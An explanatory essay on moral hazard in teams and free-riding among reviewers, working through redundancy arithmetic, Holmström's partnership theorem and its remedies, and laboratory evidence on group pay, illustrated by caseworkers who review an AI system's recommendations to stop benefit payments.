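# When several people check the same decision: moral hazard in teams and free-riding among reviewers

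## What a second reviewer is supposed to add

When several people share responsibility for a result and nobody outside the team can see how hard each of them worked, each may do less than they would have done alone. Economists call this moral hazard in teams. Free-riding among reviewers is one form of it, in which two or more people check a payment, an audit file, a dose of medicine or the output of an AI system before it takes effect, and some of them rely on the others to check carefully.

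Banks have a "four-eyes rule", which requires two people to approve an action before it takes effect, and the European Union's AI Act has a similar requirement for certain biometric identifications. Both are based on the belief that a second person will catch some of the errors the first one misses. That is often right, but adding a reviewer may also make the existing reviewers so much less careful that more errors get through than before.

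### The arithmetic of redundancy

The case for a second reviewer comes from engineering, where designers duplicate a critical part so that the system survives if one copy fails. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, by Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, gives the standard calculation. If a component fails one time in ten, two independent components fail together one time in a hundred, and three fail together one time in a thousand. By the same calculation, a lone reviewer who misses one error in ten lets through 100 errors out of 1,000, and two such reviewers working independently let through 10.

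How much a second reviewer adds depends largely on whether the two reviewers are independent, meaning that one reviewer's failure to spot an error is no clue to whether the other spotted it. Duplicate machine parts rarely fail independently, according to Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004) in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, because the same outside loads may act on both, although the second part generally still lowers the chance of failure. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) gives the example of a Boeing 747, which has four engines that a cloud of volcanic ash can stop all at once. Reviewers can also miss errors for a shared reason. If nine errors in ten are plain to anyone who opens the file and the tenth is in a record that neither reviewer can see, two diligent reviewers catch 90% of errors, the same as one.

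People pose a further difficulty that engines don't, because they know about each other. *Redundant systems influences on performance* (Conte and Jacobs, 1997) contrasts the engineers' view, that safety rises with the number of back-ups, with a psychological view, that a person's motivation depends on how reliable they think the other checks are. Cymek and colleagues make the same point about operators who monitor automated plant. One motivated person can usually do the whole job of checking, and everybody knows this, so each has a reason to do less. Psychologists call the result social loafing, which means that people work less hard on a shared task than they would alone.

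### Two caseworkers and an AI system

Take an office that pays housing benefit. An AI system recommends that the office stop certain payments, and two caseworkers must both confirm a recommendation before the money stops. Either of them can block it, so a wrongful stop goes through only if both miss the error. (Oversight of AI can fall to one person or to a team; *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) allows for both.)

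Effort here means the demanding attention a caseworker gives to a file, such as opening the income records when a glance at the summary would do. Total scrutiny is the probability that at least one of the two caseworkers catches an error. It leaves out the opposite mistake, blocking a correct recommendation, which a second reviewer also has a chance to make. The office is the principal, which sets the rewards, and the caseworkers are its agents, whose hidden effort it is trying to encourage.

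Moral hazard arises when someone chooses an action that takes effort and that others cannot fully observe. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) separates it from adverse selection, which concerns what people hide about themselves before the dealings begin. In the textbook case, a fully insured driver may grow careless, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2016* (2016) explains, so insurers leave part of each loss with the driver. The benefits office has the same problem as the insurer, because it sees that a caseworker clicked "confirm" but not whether the caseworker read anything first.

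Free-riding is one form the hidden choice can take. A free-rider puts in less effort because the effort of others will produce the shared benefit anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives the example of someone who keeps polluting but still breathes air kept clean by everyone else's restraint.

An invented example shows how this can defeat a second review. Suppose one recommendation in ten is wrong. A caseworker who reads the file carefully catches 90% of the wrong ones, and one who skims catches 50%. Careful reading takes extra effort equivalent to 2.20 euros per file. Whenever a wrongful stop goes through, everyone who confirmed it bears a penalty worth 100 euros.

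A caseworker working alone reads carefully because doing so cuts the chance of a penalty from 5% to 1%, which is worth 4 euros and justifies the effort. If a colleague also checks the decision but skims it, careful reading cuts the chance from 2.5% to 0.5%, which is worth 2 euros and no longer justifies the effort. If the colleague reads carefully, it is worth only 40 cents. Both therefore skim, and the chance of catching an error falls from 90% to 75%.

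Economists call this outcome a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no one can gain by changing only their own. The two caseworkers would be better off if both read carefully, since each would save 2.40 euros in expected penalties for 2.20 euros' worth of effort, but neither can bring that about alone.

### How much slackening a pair can afford

The example had a second reviewer doing harm. A short derivation shows when this happens in general. Let a lone reviewer catch a share *p* of errors and so miss 1 − *p*. Let each of two reviewers catch a share *q*, and let their misses be independent once each has settled on a level of effort. The pair misses an error with probability (1 − *q*)². The pair does better than the lone reviewer only if

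(1 − *q*)² < 1 − *p*, that is, *q* > 1 − √(1 − *p*).

The threshold is 0.68 for *p* = 0.9 and 0.55 for *p* = 0.8. The caseworkers went from 0.9 to 0.5, well below 0.68.

These thresholds get stricter as the lone reviewer gets better. Two reviewers who would each catch 80% alone can each lose almost a third of that performance before the pair does worse than one of them alone. At 99%, each can fall only to 90%, a loss of about a tenth. Shared blind spots raise the thresholds, because the square in the formula then overstates what the pair achieves. A pair that only just clears the threshold brings a small gain for the cost of a second salary.

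For a panel of *n* reviewers, the threshold is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*n*). It drops with every added person, so a larger panel can tolerate much lazier members. Adding reviewers helps only if individual effort drops more slowly than the threshold.

### Sagan's guards

The best-known example of effort that does drop faster comes from Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear security. He argued in *Risk Analysis* in 2004 that more guards at nuclear facilities might produce less security. Bunn (2004), in a reply in the same issue titled *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, describes how Sagan modeled shirking. One guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so it reaches zero at six guards. Bunn then changed one assumption, multiplying everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 for each additional guard instead of subtracting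 0.15. The table shows both versions for guards whose failures are independent.

| Guards | Each guard (subtract 15 points) | Whole force | Each guard (multiply by 0.85) | Whole force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 60% | 84% | 64% | 87% |
| 3 | 45% | 83% | 54% | 90% |
| 4 | 30% | 76% | 46% | 92% |
| 5 | 15% | 56% | 39% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 33% | 91% |

Cymek and colleagues summarise Sagan's illustration in much the same way: crews of two or three do better than a single operator, but larger crews end up doing worse. So on Sagan's assumption, a second guard is still worth having. On Bunn's, the force's effectiveness peaks at five guards and declines slowly, and it takes fourteen guards to do worse than one. If each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by only 5%, the force's effectiveness climbs to nearly 100% and is still there at fifteen guards, where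 Bunn's chart ends. The same formula gives about 96% for fifty guards and under 40% for a hundred.

The illustration proves less than its fame suggests, because the 15% is an assumption and Bunn reports that no public data exist on the true size of the effect. He thinks the multiplicative version is more plausible, because many facilities employ large guard forces and their managers evidently do not expect a collapse at six. Those managers could be wrong. His better objection is that larger numbers can also raise effort. Guards who expect to be hopelessly outgunned say that they would run, but the same guards might stand and fight in a stronger force.

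Bunn suggested settling the matter with data from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage. He also noted that defenders know when an exercise is on, and that people shirk least when they know someone is watching. Testing a panel of reviewers with announced trial cases has the same problem.

A simulation of Sagan's argument points to a milder conclusion. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* models an authority that keeps hiring guards until the public feels safe. In the model, shirking alone makes the force inefficient. Extra guards become dangerous because the chance grows that one of them works for the attackers, and shirking makes that threat worse. The results depend on the model's assumptions, but they distinguish waste from harm. A panel full of free-riders can be wasteful and still catch more errors than one reviewer would.

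### Three channels

A colleague's arrival can lower a reviewer's effort through three different channels, and a cure for one may do nothing for the others.

The caseworkers were doing *substitute checks*, where one success is enough, so a colleague's effort lowers the value of one's own. Nobody reduced their penalties, but careful reading prevented fewer of them once somebody else might catch the error. With complementary tasks, which must all be done well, a colleague's effort raises the value of one's own, because there is little point in perfecting half of a file if the other half is going to be wrong. Don Norman, a design researcher, offers a possible real example of the problem with substitute checks in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). An error in NASA's Genesis spacecraft survived reviews by more than 100 people, and Norman suspects that the large number of reviewers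 contributed. However, the documents they reviewed may not have revealed the error.

*Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng 2005) models this channel mathematically. An error is present with probability π₀. Each of *n* team members chooses a probability π of missing it, at a cost *c*(π) that rises as π falls, and each bears the full penalty *B* if all of them miss it. In the equilibrium where everyone behaves alike, members reduce π until the cost of a further small cut equals the expected penalty it avoids, which is proportional to π₀π^(*n*−1)*B*. For a given π, this benefit shrinks as *n* grows, so each member is always more likely to miss an error in a larger team.

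Cheng shows that a team's failure rate falls with size only if the marginal cost of vigilance has an elasticity above 1, meaning that it drops by more than 1% when a member lets their own miss rate rise by 1%. Each further bit of relaxing then saves much less effort, so people soon stop relaxing. If a lone reviewer misses 10% of errors, then with an elasticity of 2, each of two reviewers misses about 22% and the pair misses under 5%. With an elasticity of 1, each misses 32% and the pair misses 10%, the same as the lone reviewer. With an elasticity of one half, each misses 46% and the pair misses 22%, more than twice as many as the lone reviewer.

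The bad case depends on both people behaving alike. That last curve also has an equilibrium in which one person checks as if alone and the other does nothing, so the pair catches only what one person would.

*Lost attribution* is a separate problem, in which the outcome shows whether the panel succeeded or failed but not who did what. If the two caseworkers return one joint verdict, the office can't tell from a blocked recommendation which of them spotted the error. Suppose the office instead records each verdict separately and charges a caseworker 100 euros for every error they personally miss, even if the colleague catches it. Careful reading is then worth 4 euros again, as it is for a caseworker working alone, and both read carefully. An experiment in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* supports this, since people who expected feedback on their own performance checked about as much in a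 pair as people did alone.

In *Productivity Loss in Performance Groups*, Shepperd (1993) gives three reasons people put little effort into group work: they see no value in contributing, see no link between their contribution and a good outcome, or find contributing too burdensome. Substitute checks and lost attribution both weaken the link between contribution and outcome. Substitute checks reduce how much a reviewer's effort affects whether the error gets through, while lost attribution reduces how much it affects the reviewer's pay.

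*Diluted stake* lowers the value at stake for each reviewer, whose share of the reward or penalty shrinks as reviewers join. If the office charges a single penalty of 100 euros for a wrongful stop and splits it between the two caseworkers, each stands to lose 50. Careful reading would then be worth 2 euros even to a caseworker whose colleague never opened a file, so a caseworker who finds it 2.20 euros' worth of trouble would not do it. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* gives the general form: a person who receives a share α of the joint return weighs only α times the product of an extra hour's work against the whole burden of that hour, and so stops too early. The economist Bengt Holmström proved in 1982 that when effort is hidden, no way of dividing the whole return among the members will in general fix this.

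## Holmström's partnership: why a shared reward lowers effort

Holmström's proof concerns a partnership, a team whose members divide everything they produce among themselves. In 1972 Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued that a team needs a monitor to stop its members from slackening, and that the monitor will watch them properly only if he or she keeps whatever is left after paying everyone else. According to 鵜野 (2024), in the Japanese review *階層組織の失敗* (roughly, "The Failure of Hierarchical Organisation"), this view dominated until Holmström (1982) proposed a simpler explanation in *Moral Hazard in Teams*. Holmström traced the low effort to the requirement that the members' shares add up to the output. An owner can remove that requirement without watching anybody, by being prepared to withhold the output when there is too little of it.

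That would suit the benefits office, because checking how carefully a caseworker read a file takes about as much work as rereading it. It is less clear whether the remedy would work there, and much of the later literature is about its defects.

### The partnership as a game

A team has *n* members, with *n* at least 2. Member *i* chooses an effort *aᵢ*, which costs that member *vᵢ*(*aᵢ*), measured in money. Each further unit of effort costs more than the last. The efforts together produce an output worth *x*, and nobody can observe anything except *x*. A sharing rule therefore has only the output to go on. It pays member *i* an amount *sᵢ*(*x*), and the payments must use up the output exactly:

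*s₁*(*x*) + … + *sₙ*(*x*) = *x*, for every possible *x*.

Economists call this a balanced budget. The rule may fine some members by setting their payments below zero, provided that the fines go to other members. Each member chooses the effort that maximizes *sᵢ*(*x*) − *vᵢ*(*aᵢ*), given what the others do.

The efficient efforts maximise the surplus, which is the output minus everybody's effort costs. In *Moral hazard in teams*, lecture notes that fill gaps in Holmström's published proof, Border (2004) shows that if a team maximises the surplus and pays out the whole output, no other arrangement would make every member better off. Holmström's theorem is that if the efficient plan requires some effort from everyone, no balanced sharing rule, meaning one that pays out the whole output, makes that plan a Nash equilibrium, so at least one member can always gain by choosing a different effort.

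### Why no sharing rule works

The quick argument uses derivatives. At the efficient efforts, the last bit of effort by each member must add exactly as much to the output as it costs:

∂*x*/∂*aᵢ* = *vᵢ*′(*aᵢ*).

A member acting alone compares that cost with the resulting rise in his or her own pay, and so stops where

*sᵢ*′(*x*) · ∂*x*/∂*aᵢ* = *vᵢ*′(*aᵢ*).

Both conditions hold only if *sᵢ*′(*x*) = 1, so every member must receive the whole of each extra euro the team produces. But the payments add up to *x*, so their rates of increase add up to 1, while even a team of two would need them to add up to 2.

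Border calls this a "fake proof" because it covers only sharing rules that have a derivative. A rule that pays a bonus once output reaches a certain level has a jump, so the argument doesn't rule it out. The full proof compares amounts of money instead of slopes.

Suppose some balanced rule did make the efficient efforts an equilibrium, and call the resulting output *x*\*. Take a small sum ε. For each member *j* there is some cut in effort that would lower the output by exactly ε if everyone else kept working efficiently. Let *gⱼ* be the effort cost that *j* saves by making this cut. To deter *j*, the rule must take away at least that much:

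*sⱼ*(*x*\*) − *sⱼ*(*x*\* − ε) ≥ *gⱼ*.

The output is *x*\* − ε whoever slackened, and the rule depends on nothing else. It therefore has to impose all *n* of these pay cuts together. Adding them up, and using the fact that the payments always sum to the output, gives

ε ≥ *g₁* + … + *gₙ*.

But at the efficient efforts, the last euro of output costs each member almost exactly one euro of effort, so the difference between each *gⱼ* and ε becomes negligible relative to ε as ε shrinks. For small ε, the right-hand side is therefore nearly *n*ε, which is greater than ε when *n* is at least 2.

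Suppose one of two partners works less, which costs the firm one euro and saves that partner nearly a euro's worth of effort. Deterring this requires cutting the partner's pay by nearly a euro. Nobody knows which partner worked less, so both must lose that amount. But a balanced rule pays out everything the firm earns, so it can cut their combined pay by only one euro, which is too little to deter both.

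### How far effort falls

The theorem proves that effort will differ from the efficient level, but not by how much, which depends on how quickly effort becomes burdensome. Suppose each unit of effort adds 1 euro to the output, whoever supplies it, and an effort of *e* costs a member *eᵏ*/*k* euros, where *k* is above 1 and sets how steeply the cost rises. The marginal cost of effort is then *e*^(*k*−1). Efficiency requires this to equal 1, so each of the *n* members should supply one unit, for a team total of *n* units.

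If the members split the output equally, an extra unit of effort brings its supplier only 1/*n* of a euro. Each member therefore stops at

*e* = *n*^(−1/(*k*−1)),

and the team's total effort is *n* times that, or

*n*^((*k*−2)/(*k*−1)).

The exponent is negative if *k* is below 2, zero at *k* = 2 and positive above it.

| Members | Efficient total | *k* = 1.5: each | Total | *k* = 2: each | Total | *k* = 3: each | Total |
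|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.32 | 3.16 |

At *k* = 1.5, ten people together put in a tenth of the effort one person would put in alone. At *k* = 3, they put in about three times as much as one person, which is less than a third of the efficient amount. A team of four achieves 16% of the maximum surplus at *k* = 1.5, 44% at *k* = 2 and 69% at *k* = 3.

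Doubling the team halves each member's reward for extra effort, so members cut back until their marginal cost of effort also halves. With *k* = 2, they halve their effort, and the larger team's total effort is the same as the smaller team's. With *k* = 1.5, marginal cost responds less to effort, so members must cut their effort to a quarter to halve it. Cheng's condition for larger teams to be more reliable has the same form. It requires the elasticity of marginal cost, here *k* − 1, to exceed 1.

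These figures measure total effort, not the probability that somebody catches an error. They show only the effect of diluting each member's stake, because members' efforts add together and a colleague's diligence neither raises nor lowers the value of one's own. No source gives a value of *k* for reading files. If the fiftieth file of the day is about as tiresome as the tenth, *k* is low and sharing the reward reduces effort the most. If fatigue sets in quickly, *k* is higher and sharing reduces effort less.

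### A bonus pool for reviewers

Reviewers who share a bonus pool face the same problem as Holmström's partners. Suppose ten caseworkers at a benefits office each check 100 files of their own every month, and ten files in each hundred contain a wrong recommendation. A careful reader finds nine of the ten and a skimmer finds five. Careful reading takes effort that a caseworker values at 220 euros a month, and each error caught saves the office 100 euros. The office knows how many errors the group caught but not who caught them, so it divides all the savings equally among the caseworkers.

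A caseworker who reads carefully puts in 220 euros' worth of effort and adds four catches, or 400 euros, to the pool, but gets back only 40 euros of it. All ten therefore skim, and each receives 500 euros. If all ten read carefully, each would receive 900 euros and, after subtracting the 220 euros' worth of effort, be 180 euros better off. No two caseworkers read the same file, so none of them skimmed because a colleague would also check it.

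Real pools usually share out only part of the gain, which weakens the incentive further. 鵜野 discusses a plan that the chemicals company Du Pont introduced for its fibres division in 1988. Jean Tanner, a marketing specialist there, said the plan made her feel less like a tenant and more like a homeowner, and that she was thinking of cutting her advertising budget. If she saved $10,000 and half of it went into a bonus pool shared among 20,000 employees, her reward would be 25 cents. She was still keen to save the money, so the theorem's assumption that members care only about pay and effort does not fully describe people. Laboratory experiments with shared pay have also found behaviour that the theory does not predict.

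### An owner who keeps the money

Holmström's remedy drops the requirement that the payments add up to the output. The team promises member *i* a bonus *bᵢ* if the output reaches the efficient level *x*\*, and nothing if it falls short. Each bonus must exceed the member's cost of working efficiently, and together the bonuses must not exceed *x*\*. Such bonuses exist whenever *x*\* exceeds the members' total cost of working efficiently. If everyone else is working efficiently, a member who slackens even slightly loses the whole bonus, so no member gains by slackening.

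The office could set the ten caseworkers a target of 90 catches a month and pay each of them 250 euros for meeting it. If one of them skimmed, the total would fall to 86, and that caseworker would lose the bonus to save 220 euros of effort. So everyone reads carefully, and the office keeps 6,500 of the 9,000 euros it saves, compared with 5,000 if it paid no bonuses and everyone skimmed.

The team cannot run this scheme by itself. Once output has fallen short, every member would rather share it than throw it away, and if they all expect to share it, the threat deters nobody. The money has to go to an outsider who has no reason to give it back. The outsider does none of the work and does not monitor the members. *Contract Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2016), the background paper to Holmström's Nobel prize, describes the result as a reason for firms to have outside owners. Members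 could also post a bond in advance, as 鵜野 notes, although that fails if they do not have the money.

The target bonus has a second equilibrium in which nobody works. If the other nine caseworkers skim, a tenth who reads carefully brings the total only to 54, which is short of the target, and gets no bonus. Later work on unequal bonuses for identical members addresses this problem.

Luck weakens the incentive more. The example assumed that a careful reader finds exactly nine errors in ten. If a careful reader instead has a 90% chance of finding each error and a skimmer a 50% chance, ten careful readers reach 90 catches in only 58% of months, and nine careful readers and a skimmer do so in 14%. Reading carefully therefore raises a caseworker's chance of the bonus by 44 percentage points, which is worth 111 euros when the bonus is 250. The office would have to double the bonus to about 500 euros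 to make careful reading worthwhile, and even if all ten read carefully, they would get no bonus in about four months out of ten.

An office could reduce undeserved punishments by lowering the target and making the penalty harsher. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes a similar result by James Mirrlees for a single worker whose output varies along a bell curve. The employer can get as close as it likes to the efficient outcome by punishing only results so bad that a diligent worker almost never produces them, if there is no limit on how severe the punishment can be. Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic.

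He also explains why people game pay that jumps at a target. A salesperson who has already earned the month's bonus, or has no hope of earning it, has a reason to push sales into the next month. Caseworkers with 90 catches by the twentieth of the month would have no reason to read the remaining files carefully. A linear scheme pays the same amount for every sale, so the incentive never changes.

### The owner's interest in failure

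The outsider who collects the forfeited money, here the office, can profit when the team misses its target. If one caseworker skims, the office saves 8,600 euros and pays no bonuses, which leaves it 2,100 euros better off than if all ten had read carefully. It could secretly offer one of them 300 euros to skim. That caseworker would receive more than the bonus and avoid 220 euros of effort, the office would keep 8,300 euros, and the other nine would get no bonus despite reading carefully.

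Eswaran and Kotwal (1984) raised this objection in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking* and used it to explain why firms that supervise their staff are far more common than firms that use Holmström's scheme. The scheme needs no supervision, so it ought to be cheaper than paying managers. They argued that members who suspect the outsider of wanting them to fail have no reason to trust the contract. Bringing in a second outsider to guarantee the first one's honesty would only raise the same problem again.

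Gaynor (1989), in *The presence of moral hazard in budget breaking*, replied by designing a payment scheme that gives the outsider no reason to cheat. In 鵜野's account, the members can see the output and can dismiss the outsider afterwards. The team can always reach the target if everyone works, so a missed target proves that something dishonest happened. An outsider who expects to be dismissed for a missed target will not interfere with the team, and competition for such posts has a similar effect.

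The reply works well when luck doesn't affect the result. But if honest people miss a target in four months out of ten, a miss does not show that anyone shirked. Caseworkers also cannot dismiss the benefits office.

A dispute about the measurement may be more likely than bribery. At Du Pont, union representative Wayne Jefferson worried that management would write down assets and so make the year's profit miss its target. He asked how the workers would know whether they had met the target. A benefits office that paid for 90 catches would also decide which blocked payments counted as errors.

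### Doing without the outsider

The theorem assumes that members value every euro alike. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) showed that the theorem can fail if members are risk-averse, meaning that they would pay to avoid a gamble. The threat of a lottery among the members can then deter shirking without any money leaving the team.

Suppose four partners have an efficient output of 4, normally receive 1 each, and can each afford to lose 10. Under what Rasmusen calls a "scapegoat" contract, an output just below 4 leads to a random draw in which one partner pays 10 and the other three share the proceeds, receiving about 4.67 each. Under a "massacre" contract, three partners pay 10 each and the fourth collects about 34. Both contracts are balanced, meaning that the payments add up to the output, and the average partner still receives about 1. Partners who cared only about averages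 would therefore still slacken, but partners who dislike risk will work to avoid the draw. Rasmusen proved that if any balanced contract can make the partners efficient, the massacre contract can, because its lottery is the riskiest possible. The partners must also be either wealthy enough to suffer a large loss or sufficiently averse to risk.

The lottery's advantage is that nobody outside the team profits from a shortfall. But before the draw, all the partners would prefer to call it off, so it has to be held immediately after a shortfall, before they can renegotiate. After the draw, the winners will block any change.

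Rasmusen concedes that random punishments may be morally distressing, but he compares them with the penalties for losing a tournament in which luck plays a part, which most people consider fair. In his model nobody is punished, because nobody shirks. But careful reviewers sometimes miss errors, so an office that fined a randomly chosen reviewer for every shortfall would regularly fine people who had done nothing wrong.

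Legros and Matthews (1993), in *Efficient and nearly efficient partnerships*, found other partnerships to which the theorem does not apply. In some of them, members choose from a fixed list of effort levels, whereas Holmström's members can slacken by any amount. If slackening by one caseworker always costs the pool 300 euros and slackening by another always costs 400, the size of the shortfall shows who slackened. A rule can then fine that person and give the money to the other, which keeps the budget balanced.

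Another group has what economists call a Leontief technology, in which inputs are useful only in fixed proportions. Suppose two caseworkers check different parts of the same file, and the review is worth only as much as the poorer part. Improving the review by one euro's worth takes more effort from both, so at the efficient level their marginal costs add up to one euro. If each caseworker's marginal cost is 50 cents, half the output gives each of them the right incentive, and equal sharing does not lower their effort.

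Legros and Matthews also showed that partnerships with smooth costs can come close to efficiency if one partner occasionally takes an inefficient action on purpose. For example, if two partners, Ana and Ben, produce output equal to the sum of their efforts, and an effort of *e* costs *e*²/2, each should supply 1. Ben always does, while Ana does so 99 times out of 100 and supplies no effort the other time. Her pay rises with output by exactly enough to cover the cost of her effort, so she is equally well off either way.

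When Ana works, Ben can slacken unnoticed, because the output is the same as if she had rested and he had worked. When she rests, an output below 1 can only be his fault, and the rule fines him and pays the fine to her. Ben gains about 0.25 by slackening and runs a 1% risk of exposure, so exposure must cost him about 25, more than twelve times what the pair normally produces. If Ana rested more often, the fine could be smaller, but the partnership would waste more. Legros and Matthews conclude that partners can come as close to efficiency as the liability they can bear allows. Few employers could fine a reviewer twelve times the value of the work.

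### Recording who did what

All of these contracts use only a single figure for the whole team. In his 1982 paper, Holmström also asked when more information is worth having. His answer builds on the informativeness principle, which says that an employer should make pay depend on an additional signal if and only if the signal adds to what is already known about the person's actions, so even a noisy signal can be useful.

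Holmström's lecture illustrates the principle with burglary insurance. If the householder's precautions affect whether a break-in happens but not how much the burglar takes, the size of the loss gives the insurer no information about those precautions. The insurer should therefore deduct a fixed sum from every claim and pay the rest.

A log of each caseworker's verdicts clearly meets the test. The theorem's proof depends on the output being the same whoever slackened, and the log shows who did. Even a second figure for the whole group may be enough. According to *Joint Production in Teams*, a discussion paper from the Centre for Economic Policy Research, an efficient and balanced scheme generally exists if and only if the number of output measures exceeds the members' total number of effort choices divided by *n* − 1. One measure is never enough, which agrees with Holmström. For three or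 more members who each choose a single effort, two measures are enough, and a pair needs three. The benefits office might count both the wrongful stops the group prevented and the correct recommendations it blocked. The measures help only if they change in different ways depending on who slackens.

Comparing members can also be informative. If forged payslips make one month's errors unusually hard to spot, every caseworker's catches will fall. A caseworker who catches fewer than usual but as many as colleagues with similar files has probably not slackened, and basing the bonus on the comparison keeps the shared bad luck from reducing it. Holmström writes in the abstract that "competition per se is worthless", meaning that comparison has no benefit beyond the information it provides.

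*Teams and Tournaments in Relational Contracts* (Kvaløy and Olsen, 2013) studies employers whose promises to staff can't be enforced in court, and who keep them to preserve the working relationship. When the employer can observe each person's output, a tournament becomes more efficient as members join, whereas sharing the reward equally becomes less efficient.

Rewarding individual results also has drawbacks. In his lecture, Holmström warns that ranking people who work together harms cooperation or encourages them to collude. He also warns that people neglect the unmeasured parts of a job when the measured parts pay well, and that the right response may be weak incentives for everything. Reviewers paid only for catching errors would have an incentive to block doubtful but correct recommendations.

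### When the designer does not know every option

Each contract so far assumes that its writer knows every action the members could take. *Robust Incentives for Teams* (Dai and Toikka, 2017) drops that assumption. In the paper's model, the employer knows some of the members' possible actions, suspects there are others, and judges a contract by the worst result it could lead to. The employer cannot fine anyone.

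A tournament between two workers, in which the one with the higher output wins a bonus, does badly on this test. Suppose each worker also has an option, such as sabotage or taking credit for the other's work, that takes no effort and beats any ordinary effort by the other. A worker who is the only one to use it is certain to win the bonus, but if both use it, nothing gets done. The only equilibrium is for both to use it, so the employer pays the bonus for no output.

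Dai and Toikka prove that a contract gives a good guarantee only if the members' pay rises and falls together, in fixed proportion. Otherwise somebody may find a way to gain at a colleague's expense. Holmström's target bonus meets this condition, since either everyone gets paid or nobody does. However, it leaves the members free to gain at the employer's expense, for example by reaching the target and then stopping. To prevent that as well, the contract must give each member a fixed share of the output's value. Such a contract offers the best guarantee even when the employer has good records of individual performance.

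If its shares are fixed, the bonus pool that made ten caseworkers skim is a contract of this type. Dai and Toikka do not claim that such a contract cures free-riding. In their model, a team is worth forming only if it would still make a surplus after the designer had inflated every member's costs, and the free-rider problem determines how hard that condition is to meet. A fixed share is safe because it gives members no reason to work against one another, but the incentive can still be too weak to get them to put in effort.

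Whether the benefits office should pay for individual verdicts therefore depends on how easily the caseworkers can hurt one another or manipulate the record. If they check separate files and enter their verdicts before seeing anyone else's, they have little chance to take credit for another's catch or withhold help, so the worst case is unlikely. If they discuss files, pass on tips and can disagree about who found an error, individual bonuses could end the cooperation that made the group useful.

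## Group pay in the laboratory and the factory

Holmström's theorem predicts that people who share what they produce will put in less effort, and if the cost of effort is known, the theory also predicts how much less. A laboratory suits this test because the experimenter sets the cost. Nalbantian and Schotter (1997), in *Productivity Under Group Incentives*, tested the prediction with 408 students at New York University, and most groups ended up close to the predicted low effort. Evidence from real workplaces is less discouraging.

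### Six students and one payoff

Each student typed a number from 0 to 100, which stood for effort, although the instructions never used that word. Typing *e* cost the student *e*²/100 "francs", which the experimenters converted into dollars at the end. A computer added up the six numbers in each group, added a random amount between −40 and +40 to represent luck, and multiplied the total by 1.5 to get the group's revenue. Students saw their group's result but never one another's numbers. The same six stayed together anonymously for 25 rounds, then played 25 more under a different pay rule.

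One more unit of effort adds 1.5 francs to revenue, so the efficient choice is 75, where a further unit also costs 1.5 francs. Under equal sharing, a student receives only 0.25 francs for that extra unit, so one who cares only about money should type 12.5 whatever the others do. Because cost rises with the square of effort, as in the *k* = 2 case of Holmström's partnership, the predicted total for all six is 75, the same as for one person working alone.

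In the 33 groups that started with equal sharing, students typed an average of 34.9 in the first round, almost three times the prediction. By the last round the average had fallen to 18.6. Six students then supplied about 112 units together, 50% more than one person working for himself or herself, but only a quarter of the efficient 450. Reviewers do the same task for far longer than 25 rounds, so the last-round average is probably the better guide to their behavior.

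### Targets, rival teams and inspections

Nalbantian and Schotter also tried several other ways of paying the students, keeping the cost of effort the same.

| Scheme | How it paid | Predicted effort | What the students did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue sharing | Equal split | 12.5 | Fell from 34.9 to 18.6 |
| Target contract | Equal split if revenue reached 675 francs, otherwise about 1 franc each | 75 | Began well, then dropped after repeated misses |
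| Profit sharing | Equal split if revenue reached 112.5 francs, otherwise nothing | 19.1 | Stayed low, with little difference between groups |
| Gainsharing | As profit sharing, but with the group's own past output as the target | None possible | Less than under competition |
| Competing teams | Equal split, but the losing team paid 360 francs to the winner | 75 | Highest average of the group schemes |
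| Inspection, 70% chance | 112.5 francs for typing 75, or 18.75 if caught below it | 75 | Median at the efficient level |
| Inspection, 30% chance | The same | 0 | Median near 0, higher at times among newcomers |

The group schemes that should have produced full effort fell well short of it. In the last five rounds, average output under each was below 300, or 50 per student.

The target contract, Holmström's threat to withhold the output, fell furthest short of its prediction. The students' earnings suggest why. If all six typed 75, luck alone would make them miss the target about half the time, and a miss cost each of them 55 francs. If one typed 0, the other five were certain to lose 55 francs each. Typing 0 guaranteed a student about 1 franc, so a few bad rounds were enough to make caution attractive. Nalbantian and Schotter call such an equilibrium "vulnerable" because people lose heavily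 when their colleagues make mistakes. They also tried a lower target and a version without luck, and competing teams still did better than either.

Students risked smaller losses when teams competed. If everyone typed 75, a student on the losing team lost about 7 francs on average and never more than 14. Competing teams produced more on average than groups under any of the target-based schemes, and their results varied less from group to group than under the target contract or gainsharing.

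*Team Incentives* (2013) describes a field experiment in which teams within a firm competed for a money prize. The tournament raised average productivity by 24%, but only because the best teams improved. Ranking the teams without a prize lowered average productivity by 14% because the weakest teams did worse. An office that made panels of reviewers compete might therefore get better work from its best panel without improving the weak panel it was concerned about.

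The inspection schemes dropped group pay. A student who typed 75 earned 56.25 francs after costs. A student who typed 0 could expect about 47 francs if the chance of inspection was 70%, and about 84 if it was 30%. So only the 70% chance should deter shirking. The students mostly behaved accordingly, though only 30 took part in these sessions.

With these payments, inspection deters shirking only if its probability is above 60%. If the probability were 30%, the gap between the two wages would have to double, to 187.5 francs. A student working efficiently brings in only 112.5 francs, so the employer would have to fine people or pay them more than they produce. In a benefits office, rereading 60% of a caseworker's files would take more than half of another caseworker's time. The office could inspect fewer files if it were able to impose heavier penalties.

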